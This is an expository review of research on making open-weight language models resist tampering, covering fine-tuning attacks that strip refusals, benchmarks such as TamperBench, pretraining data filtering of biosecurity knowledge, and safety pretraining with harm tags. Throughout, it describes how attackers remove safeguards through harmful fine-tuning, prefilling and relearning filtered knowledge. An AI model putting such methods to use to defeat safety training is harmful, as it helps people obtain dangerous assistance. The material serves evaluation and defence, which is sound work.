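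Safety training seems not to have really removed the knowledge in some models, because further training on unrelated text brought it back. Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored a RepNoise-trained model's willingness to answer harmful questions, and fine-tuning a TAR-trained model on the text that TAR was meant to preserve restored much of its biosecurity score. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid leading methods for removing knowledge.

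Qi and colleagues separate two goals for a defence. Average-case safety means ordinary users won't accidentally remove the safeguards, while worst-case security means nobody can remove them on purpose. A defence that achieves only the first is acceptable, as long as its developers say so. They compare this to burglary ratings for safes, one of which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They recommend that developers state which changes to the weights a defence should survive, design attacks specifically against it, repeat every test with different random seeds, and report the worst case.

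In the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a later version, they claim resistance to hundreds of steps and thank several of the Princeton and Google researchers for discussions.

### TamperBench

By 2026 developers had proposed dozens of defences and tested them in different ways. Papers often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while outside testers found that the best methods withstood several hundred, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026). Casper and colleagues also say that attackers have consistently undone leading methods within dozens of steps.

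Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare models and defences under the same attacks. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B. The nine attacks were two forms of harmless fine-tuning, six of harmful fine-tuning, and one that disturbs the activations without changing the weights. For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 configurations and kept the most damaging one.

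An automated grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. A second test measured general ability with questions on many academic subjects. TamperBench reports

the highest harmfulness H(c) over all configurations c for which A(c) ≥ 0.9 · A₀

where A₀ is the model's ability before tampering and A(c) its ability afterwards. An attack may therefore cost the model no more than 10% of its original ability.

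Without that limit, the search could choose an attack that destroys much of the model's ability. Qwen3 8B, a model from Alibaba, scored 59% on the ability test before tampering. When the researchers let the search maximise harmfulness alone, it found a version that was rated very harmful but scored only 18% on the ability test. Such a model may comply with any request and write confident instructions, but those instructions are unlikely to be useful. Under the 10% limit, a tampered Qwen3 8B has to score at least 53.1%. The limit also makes the reported harmfulness figures somewhat conservative, since raising it to 20% produced higher scores.

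No model did well, and even with the limit, each of the 21 had a worst-case score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most damaging attack on 14 of the models was a form of fine-tuning based on competing objectives, the conflict between instructions and safety training that Wei and colleagues had described in 2023. It averaged 0.84, but two simpler forms of harmful fine-tuning came close, at 0.82 and 0.81.

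Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests. After one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and its 8-billion-parameter version 0.83, while Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and its 8-billion-parameter version 0.81. After the attack based on competing objectives, Qwen3 32B scored 0.88 and the smaller version 0.89.

Most defences made little difference. TAR did best among the five defended versions of Llama 3 8B, lowering the worst-case harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. But its ability score was about 0.18 before any tampering, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of that drop, and wrong answers for the rest. TamperBench limits the loss of ability relative to each model's starting score, so attacks on TAR had to preserve only this lower level. Since the harmfulness score is also higher for specific and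 convincing answers, part of TAR's apparent safety may just reflect its lower ability.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves, producing another 21 defended versions. Four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two chat models. Two others reduced the Llama models' ability scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet harmfulness still averaged at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

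Defences worked better against a deliberately weakened attack that used less training and mostly harmless data. The researchers tuned Booster, a defence meant to make a model less sensitive to harmful training data, against this attack, then searched again for the best weakened attack on the defended model. Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness stayed at 0.82 or higher with every defence tuned this way. How effective a defence appears therefore depends heavily on how much effort the tester assumes an attacker will make.

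### Base and post-trained models

TamperBench also compared base models with their post-trained versions after tampering. Post-trained Qwen3 models were generally less harmful than their base versions. For the 4-billion-parameter pair, average harmfulness under malicious attacks was 0.76 for the post-trained model and 0.84 for the base model. Post-trained Llama 3 models were usually more harmful than their base versions, clearly at 1 billion parameters but only slightly at 3 and 8 billion.

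The score's components help explain this. Tampered Llama models refused about equally often whether or not they had been post-trained, but the post-trained ones wrote better answers to harmful requests. Post-training had made them better assistants, and tampering did not remove that skill. Tampered Qwen3 models that had been post-trained refused more often than those that had not, and wrote worse answers to harmful requests. Alibaba has not disclosed enough about its training for the researchers to identify the cause, so the comparison gives no general reason to expect post-training to make a model harder or easier to tamper with.

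### Longer simulated attacks

TAR is expensive because it simulates a new attack for every update to the model, which keeps the simulated attacks short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced a method called PATCHER that runs longer attacks and reuses each one. If an attack moves the weights by δ, the next several updates minimise

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

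where L is the loss for giving safe answers and α sets how much the attacked version counts. The paper's mathematical analysis shows that a short simulated attack gives a poor estimate of how to resist a long one. Reusing δ for a limited time adds only a small further error.

The researchers tested it on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using three sets of harmful fine-tuning data. The table gives the success rate of harmful requests from one of their three test sets.

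| Attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack dataset | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| Second attack dataset | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Third attack dataset | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

The paper's headline reductions of 53% to 68% all come from the first dataset. On the third, PATCHER's reductions compared with ordinary safety training were smaller, from 6% on the test set shown here to 38% on another. TAR did worse than ordinary safety training throughout, although a competitor ran these tests, on a much smaller model than TAR's developers used. Hossain and colleagues didn't include PATCHER in TamperBench. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against more varied tampering might give more general protection, which would address the uneven results across these datasets.

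Fine-tuning is only one way to tamper with a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can often manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources, so tests that cover only fine-tuning are incomplete.

### Repair after harmless fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to remove its safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning substantially increased harmfulness in every case tested. The damage was hard to measure precisely, because changing only the random seed moved one small Llama model's score from 0.73 to 0.82. In TamperBench, harmless fine-tuning brought Llama 3 8B to an average harmfulness of 0.35, compared with 0.85 under malicious attacks.

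Accidental damage is an easier problem because the person who causes it is willing to fix it. The repair can come after the fine-tuning and doesn't have to withstand someone trying to undo it. Guo and colleagues had already shown that ten safety examples could restore a model's refusals after a small amount of harmless training.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) designed a training-free repair for organisations that download fine-tuned models from public websites. It uses the finding that refusal depends heavily on certain directions in a network's activations. They calculate the average difference between the original chat model's activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They then turn this into a small, removable change to the weights that strengthens the same signal in any fine-tuned version of the model. For small models, the calculation takes a minute or two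 on a single graphics processor.

They tested the patch on public models, using 15 benchmarks that cover safety, help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. Higher scores are better on all four measures, and the overall score is their average.

| Average score out of 100 | Original chat model | After fine-tuning | With the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
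| Llama 3.2 1B, overall | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, safety | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, overall | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, overall | 52.8 | 46.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, overall | 54.4 | 50.8 | 50.5 |

On the Llama 3.2 models, the patch raised the safety score by about 8.5 points, more than making up for the 4.9 points lost in fine-tuning. It recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points lost overall. On the small Qwen3 models it recovered 2.8 of 7.7 points, but fine-tuning had harmed these models mainly by making them refuse harmless requests, and the patch made this slightly worse. On Qwen3.5 27B, the safety score rose by 5.6 points but the score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell by 7.6, so the overall score was slightly lower than without the patch.

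These averages are approximate. The fine-tuned models included some that their makers had deliberately made unsafe, and the Llama 3.2 group also included the base model. Three language models judged the answers, and all agreed on only 22.4% of them. Relying on one judge could turn the safety gain on the small models into a loss. The patch also lowered the overall score of three of the eight Llama 3.2 models.

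Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch resists determined attackers. They didn't test it against prompts optimised to defeat it, and anyone who has the weights can remove it.

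## 2025: leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

All the defences described so far try to keep people from extracting dangerous material that a model has already learned. A developer could instead remove that material from the text before pretraining. Someone who then removed the model's refusals could get it to answer dangerous questions, but the answers would be of little use because the model never learned the material.

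*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, when other public studies had stopped below 2 billion. The researchers worked at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tried to remove biology that might help someone develop a biological weapon.

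### How the filter worked

The researchers pretrained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from about 410 million web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half a mix of scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles and question-and-answer text.

To find the documents to remove, the researchers began with 15,231 papers that experts had marked as relevant to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from each paper, then rechecked each term individually. The researchers dropped terms that appeared mostly in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178 terms. A program flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

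Searching for words takes little compute but is imprecise. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The second stage therefore used a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, to check only the flagged documents. Nearly all the expert-marked texts were scientific articles, so the researchers had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and magazine-style articles to help the classifier learn to recognise the same knowledge in other forms. They also set the classifier to be very cautious, rejecting a document if any part scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

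They concentrated on two versions of the filter. The *strong filter* deleted every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the web pages and 9.36% of the final mixture. The *weak filter* treated the web pages the same way, but in the final mixture it kept flagged documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed only 4.96% of that mixture. They replaced the removed text with other text and trained every model on the same number of tokens.

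Applying both stages to the whole collection, including building the classifier, took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations on graphics processors. Training one model took 3.14 × 10²², so filtering added 0.83% to the computation needed for training. The weak filter added 0.61%.

### Measuring what a model doesn't know

Like the TAR developers, the researchers used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The questions came from WMDP-Bio, a public set that covers virology, genetics and laboratory methods close to weapons work but is itself fairly harmless. Random guessing scores 25%, as it did in the TAR tests.

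A model can score much higher than 25% without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%. When the researchers showed three capable language models only the options, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, nearly a third of the test. A filtered model that could use the same clues in the options would seem to know more biology than it does.

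To deal with this, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 guessable questions, leaving 868. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options together. Instead, a program computes the probability that the model gives to each answer as a continuation of the question, corrects for length, and picks the highest. Without the correction, it would almost never pick a long answer over a short one. An answer of three tokens with probability 0.2 each has a total probability of 0.008, while one of ten tokens with probability 0.4 each has only about 0.0001, even though each of its tokens is twice as likely. The correction averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives −1.61 for the short answer and −0.92 for the long one, so the program picks the long one.

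| | All questions | Guessable questions removed | Options not shown | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 43% | 36% | 56% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 35% | 24% | 56% |
| Weak filter | 41% | 34% | 27% | 58% |

The filtered models scored close to chance when the answer options were hidden, but still about ten points above chance when the options were visible, even on the harder questions. They had therefore either kept some knowledge or could still guess some of the answers. To check that the filtered models weren't just unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice texts, and both improved by only about two points.

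The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The researchers found no overall loss on these tests, although the model trained with the strong filter scored 1.7 points lower on the broadest of the four.

Even the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge, though. The researchers stopped training it at 550 billion tokens because that was enough to reach 50% on the full test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which is slightly larger and was trained on far more text, scored 65% on the questions where the unfiltered model scored 43%.

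### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

An attacker with the weights can try to teach the model the knowledge left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the expert-marked papers. These included papers the experts had used to write the test questions, so the attack had nearly ideal material.

The filtered models did learn from the fine-tuning, but afterward they still scored well below the original unfiltered model. The researchers compared them with models protected after pretraining by circuit breaking, with and without the latent adversarial training that Sheshadri and colleagues had developed. They estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as these defenses did. However, they averaged the results over four attacks, and the Princeton and Google researchers who retested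 TAR had shown that an average can hide an attack that works.

Fine-tuning on harmless text gives the clearest evidence that the knowledge was missing, not just hidden. Such training had brought back much of a TAR model's biosecurity knowledge. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on encyclopaedia articles, scores on the proxy test didn't rise, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

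The researchers also tried adding false biology to the training data. A language model rewrote the removed papers with wrong facts, and the researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the last part of pretraining. This didn't help, and the models scored higher on several biology tests than with filtering alone. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

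### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions, each answerable from the summary of a biology paper. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking stopped models from using such passages, and it complemented filtering against several other attacks. But no defence they tried, alone or combined, stopped an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage.

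This weakness could be useful in a hosted model. The provider could give trusted biologists a database of sensitive papers to use with the model and withhold the database from everyone else. The developer of an open-weight model can't restrict access this way, because whoever runs the model decides what goes into the prompt.

In 2025 the researchers played down the risk in a footnote, arguing that an attacker who can find the right passage can also read it without a model's help. Their lead author, O'Brien, has since changed his mind. He wrote in 2026 that he had thought too much in terms of the chatbots of summer 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). By autumn 2026 he was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that ran his experiments, although he knew how to program. An attacker with the right documents might likewise want a model's help applying them. He now worries that the paper painted "a too rosy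 picture" and that companies will treat filtering as a sufficient safeguard for open weights.

### What relearning costs

O'Brien and colleagues conceded in the original paper that 10,000 steps is not many. Someone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands, at little extra cost. Pretraining one of their models took about 15,600 processor-hours. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the full fine-tuning attacks took about 10 processor-hours, or $50 at current prices. They describe this as enough to reverse the filtering, but the $50 attack left the model well short of the unfiltered one.

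The original paper replies that good data would be the expensive part. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and test questions cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert help. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy.

The $200,000 is a poor guide to that cost. It also paid for the exam questions and for material on cybersecurity, neither of which an attacker needs. The biology papers came from PubMed, a public database, but an attacker would still need the expertise to tell which ones matter. That may be a serious obstacle for a novice but not for a trained biologist or a government. O'Brien and colleagues say that the relationship between the effort spent on such a dataset and its effect on a model is poorly understood.

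### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering has worked less well against toxic text. Maini et al. and Li et al. had each trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful material. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to attack with prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both groups suggested that a model may have to understand bad conduct to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is true of *dispositions* but not of knowledge. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests, and it requires no precise information. A scientific fact is precise and appears in only a small part of the training text, so a developer can remove nearly every document that contains it. When the researchers retested a filtered model from Maini and colleagues, they found that filtering helped only slightly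 against fine-tuning and made prompts full of harmful examples more effective, which is consistent with their proposal.

Earlier experiments also support the hypothesis. Fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, so models evidently learn to comply with harmful requests partly by learning to comply with requests in general. No filter could remove the text that teaches this without also removing what makes an assistant useful. A handful of examples can also be enough to remove a model's refusals, whereas training on 305 million tokens of well-chosen papers didn't fully restore the missing biology knowledge.

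In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) offer a possible explanation of why a model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still refuse questions about it. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data for models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. For some models they dropped whole documents, and for others they hid only the medical words and phrases and kept the rest of each document. They then trained the largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else.

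The model trained without the medical tokens refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because it only had to distinguish unfamiliar text from familiar text. Toxic remarks are harder to recognise this way because they combine familiar words unpleasantly. However, the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for each. The model trained without whole medical documents also refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

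The distinction between knowledge and dispositions leaves out skills. Finding a flaw in a program takes some specialised facts, but mostly the ability to read and write code, which no developer wants to remove. Commenters on O'Brien's summary of the paper raised a similar problem for science. A model that knows general chemistry and reasons well might work out what the filter removed, especially if the request describes the desired effect without naming the forbidden subject. The 2025 experiments couldn't settle this, because they used small models and mostly tested recall. O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work "for a time" and then fail as models become more capable.

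### What developers have disclosed

Companies had begun to filter pretraining data for safety before *Deep Ignorance* appeared. But O'Brien and colleagues reviewed the public statements of several leading developers and found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who had the original idea for the paper, told Fortune (2025) that the companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, for competitive and copyright reasons.

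Anthropic published the most detailed account, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models, one with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one without it. Filtering out this text lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic described this as a 33% reduction, which is correct if one counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, since that fell by 2.9 points from 8.7. Filtering did not significantly reduce performance on prose, code, mathematics or science.

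Chen and colleagues had trouble judging their classifiers before training models on the filtered data. A large language model with written instructions did best on artificial test documents, but it needed too much computation to run on the whole corpus. When they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller classifier, a model trained on the remaining data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained without a filter. They suspect the test documents were too unlike real web text. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work and didn't say whether they had used the filter for any released version of Claude.

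OpenAI disclosed that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data of its open-weight gpt-oss models. It also attacked its own model through fine-tuning before release, which few developers had done. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the altered versions stayed below the level the company classes as High capability in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology version could browse the web during training, and that the altered models still did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3.

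This was a more realistic test than an exam, since the model could look up what it didn't know. But there was no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to compare it with, so the result can't show whether the filter made any difference. The model may just not have been capable enough.

### Filtering at other scales

The 2026 studies found that filtering became more effective as models grew. If it had become less effective, the results at 6.9 billion parameters would mean little for the largest models. Rathi and Radford compared models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. It would need about one 7,000th of the computation used for their largest model with hidden medical tokens, and about one 30th of that used for their largest model trained without medical documents. Both gaps widened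 with model size.

Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences the way a chatbot learns to predict words. They removed viral proteins from the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations, but the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins.

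Fine-tuning on the removed virus families restored the lost performance almost completely. It cost more for larger models, but never more than about $80. The removed sequences came from a standard research dataset, so the argument that an attacker would struggle to find good data doesn't apply here.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step in the opposite direction on the most medical text, which made it worse at predicting that text. The table shows how many million medical tokens an attacker then needed to make the model predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one. The middle column adds a standard method of removing knowledge after pretraining.

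| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then removal afterwards | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the attack about 20 times longer, with almost no effect on general text. It made the model somewhat worse at biology questions, the closest subject the researchers wanted to keep. Even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining.

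The figures in the first column are much lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their vocabulary and style, which takes little text, whereas answering exam questions requires particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi's models were also much smaller and had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 80 in *Deep Ignorance*. Still, the gap means that resistance to 300 million tokens is a result for one model on one test, not a general property of filtering.

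None of these language models was larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*. The only public comparison at the scale of a leading model comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the pretraining text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to keep general programming skill. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

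The filtered model therefore failed twice as often, on 19% of the test instead of 9.5%. O'Brien considered this a weak result. It is about what one would expect for a skill that depends heavily on ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro still did better on the test than the model it replaced.

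## 2025 and 2026: teaching safe conduct during pretraining

Leaving text out of pretraining works better for facts than for dispositions, so several groups instead trained models on harmful text, or a rewritten version of it, along with signals of how to treat it. Researchers call this safety pretraining. Its supporters hope that a model that learns safe conduct from the start will keep it after later fine-tuning, which can undo ordinary safety training.

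### Labels for good and bad text

The idea goes back to Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They argued that deleting bad text reduces a model's knowledge and variety, and that large models are slow to unlearn their training data when feedback comes only after pretraining. They proposed keeping the bad text and labeling it.

A program splits each document into sentences and scores every sentence, for instance with a classifier that estimates how toxic it is. It puts a "good" token in front of sentences that score well enough and a "bad" token in front of the others. Training is still ordinary next-token prediction, over labels and text together:

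maximise log p( c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ )

where xᵢ is a sentence and cᵢ is its label. To use the model, a program starts the text with the good label, and the model continues the way sentences with that label usually continue.

If a model learned this perfectly, the good label would filter toxic text out of its predictions, though a real network only approximates this. Suppose that at some point in a forum thread, toxic sentences have a total probability of 20%, including 4% for a particular insult, and a particular polite reply has a probability of 8%. In the perfect case, adding the good label would reduce the insult's probability to zero and raise the polite reply's to 0.08/0.8, or 10%. This is the hard ban that Korbak had described a year earlier, with the classifier determining what is banned.

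The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. Labels lowered the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the strongest alternative tested, but it reduced general ability more than labels did on two of the three tasks.

Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the labels later in training. On a test of leaking personal information, the model with labels throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 when the labels covered only the second half of training and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. Fine-tuning usually takes up an even smaller share, less than 2% of the training budget.

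The labels made attacks harder but did not stop them. Another language model wrote hostile prompts over ten rounds, building on what had worked in earlier rounds. The model trained with labels throughout leaked as much after ten rounds as a late-labelled model did after one, but the scores were still rising at the end. The attacks changed only the prompt, and the study did not test whether the training would survive a change to the weights.

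### Rewriting the harmful web

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried a much fuller version on a 1.7-billion-parameter model called SafeLM. They first scored web text for harm from 0 to 5. GPT-4 models graded a sample, and they used those grades to build a small classifier. They ran the classifier alongside a larger language model and kept the higher of the two scores to catch more harmful text.

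Another language model rewrote the text that scored 1 to 3, adding context. For example, one web page offered a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota with hardly any comment. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong. The rewritten collection totals about 100 billion tokens, in formats that include podcasts and classroom lectures.

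For the worst text, scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They often replaced "user" and "assistant" with personal names or occupations, so that the model would be trained on refusals in many settings. They also turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the same situations, which they called moral education.

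The last ingredient was a harm tag, a special token that the researchers inserted at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. The tag never appears in safe text, so the model learns to predict it only in unsafe text. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions. It develops several candidate answers in parallel and, after each new token, computes the probability that the tag comes next. It drops the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then picks the most probable text among the rest. If four candidates have tag probabilities of 30%, 12%, 2% and 1%, it drops the first two, however fluent they are. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip SafeBeam and decode in the ordinary way.

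### Where the 38.8% comes from

The paper's main result is an attack success rate of 8.4% for SafeLM, compared with 38.8% for the other model tested. Both rates were measured after the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Before that, both models had gone through the same post-training, which included refusal examples, and answered almost no harmful requests. The tests used standard harmful requests from four public test sets, so the result shows how well refusals survive harmless fine-tuning but provides little evidence about clever prompts.

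Maini and colleagues added the ingredients one at a time:

| Pretraining data | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With harm tags as well | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the results worse. Each later addition improved them, but each model also saw more safety text than the one before, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the kind of text and how much from the amount.

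The paper's most direct argument for starting early comes from comparing when the tags were introduced. After the mathematics fine-tuning, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time if the tags had been used in pretraining, and about 30% if pretraining had been ordinary and the tags were added only in the later instruction training. The paper concludes that safety training after pretraining doesn't remove what a model has already absorbed.

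That comparison may overstate the effect of the tags, though. The 8% matches the result for the complete SafeLM recipe, while the other model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text, the refusals or the moral education. Those three had already lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. A cleaner test would give both models the same rewritten data and vary only when the tags are introduced.

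### Harmless and harmful fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues retested two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, a baseline and a filtered one, and their results look much less encouraging. They trained both models for five passes on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, and filtering helped only slightly against this fine-tuning. Circuit breaking, applied after pretraining, protected the same models better.

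The two results conflict less than they seem to. O'Brien and colleagues describe their model as trained on data without toxic and harmful text, which sounds like the model in the second row of the table rather than the complete SafeLM. If so, they confirmed Maini and colleagues' finding that filtering alone doesn't help. The fine-tuning also differed. Training on mathematics problems disrupts a model's refusals as a side effect, whereas training on thousands of compliant answers directly teaches it to stop refusing.

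Later tests of SafeLM suggest that the second difference matters a lot. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned SafeLM and an ordinary safety-trained model on harmful examples. Both models then answered more than 75% of harmful requests, even though the researchers had mixed a few of each model's own post-training examples into the data as a precaution. With SafeBeam, SafeLM still answered more than 60%. Prefilling attacks also succeeded against it.

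Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, repeated the mathematics test and again found that SafeLM had an advantage. The attack success rate against SafeLM rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, while the rate against SmolLM2, a standard model of the same size, rose from 2.6% to 14.2%. They then replaced part of the mathematics data with harmful answers and used a different set of test questions. SafeLM answered 23.2% of these questions when a fifth of the data was harmful and 40.8% when two fifths was. SmolLM2 answered 57.4% when a tenth was harmful.

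SafeLM's safety training holds up well against harmless fine-tuning and fairly well against diluted harmful data, but little of it remains once the data is all harmful. It therefore protects a company that adapts the model to teach mathematics, but is at most a small obstacle to someone who downloads the weights to remove the refusals.

### The cost in general ability

Shang and colleagues also found that SafeLM was much less capable than SmolLM2. It averaged 27.4% over four tests of general ability, against 48.0% for SmolLM2 after the same post-training. It scored 26.6% on the broad knowledge test, where guessing gives 25%, and solved 5.3% of the mathematics problems, compared with 31.8% for SmolLM2. They suggest that safety pretraining may reduce general ability.

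Maini and colleagues had reported no such drawback, probably because they used a different comparison model. They compared SafeLM with a model they had trained themselves, in the same way, on ordinary web text. Shang and colleagues used the released SmolLM2, which comes from a separate training run.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of SafeLM's developers, supports this reading. It describes four more models trained on much the same recipe. All four scored between 20% and 23% on a common-sense test and between 5% and 7% on the mathematics problems, close to what Shang and colleagues measured for SafeLM. One of the four was trained only on safe text, with no rewriting, refusals or tags, so the weakness seems to come mostly from the training set-up the models share.

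Low ability could still distort the safety figures, because a model that writes badly may fail to produce an answer that a grader would count as harmful. This is a reason to doubt the exact size of the gap in Shang and colleagues' tests. The problem matters much less in the original experiment, where the two models were about equally capable.

### When to start

The four models in the follow-up differed in when, if ever, the safety material came in. Each trained on 600 billion tokens, at first only on safe text. One had the safety material from the beginning, one from 20% of the way through (120 billion tokens), one from 60% (360 billion), and one not at all.

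The best time to introduce the material depended on how the researchers generated answers. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the material was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the model with only safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, introducing it at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, introducing it at the beginning was best both before and after fine-tuning, presumably because SafeBeam relies on the model having learned a strong link between the tag and harmful text. But the SafeBeam models that started at 20% or 60% resisted computer-optimised attack text better than the one that started at zero.

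A later start also means less safety text. The model that switched at 60% saw 240 billion tokens of the new mixture instead of 600 billion. The earliest start did not always give the best results, so the amount of safety text can't be the only factor. Sam and colleagues suspect that a model benefits from learning language and general knowledge first, and that safety training that starts too early competes with this and teaches only crude rules of thumb. The study does not test this hypothesis directly.

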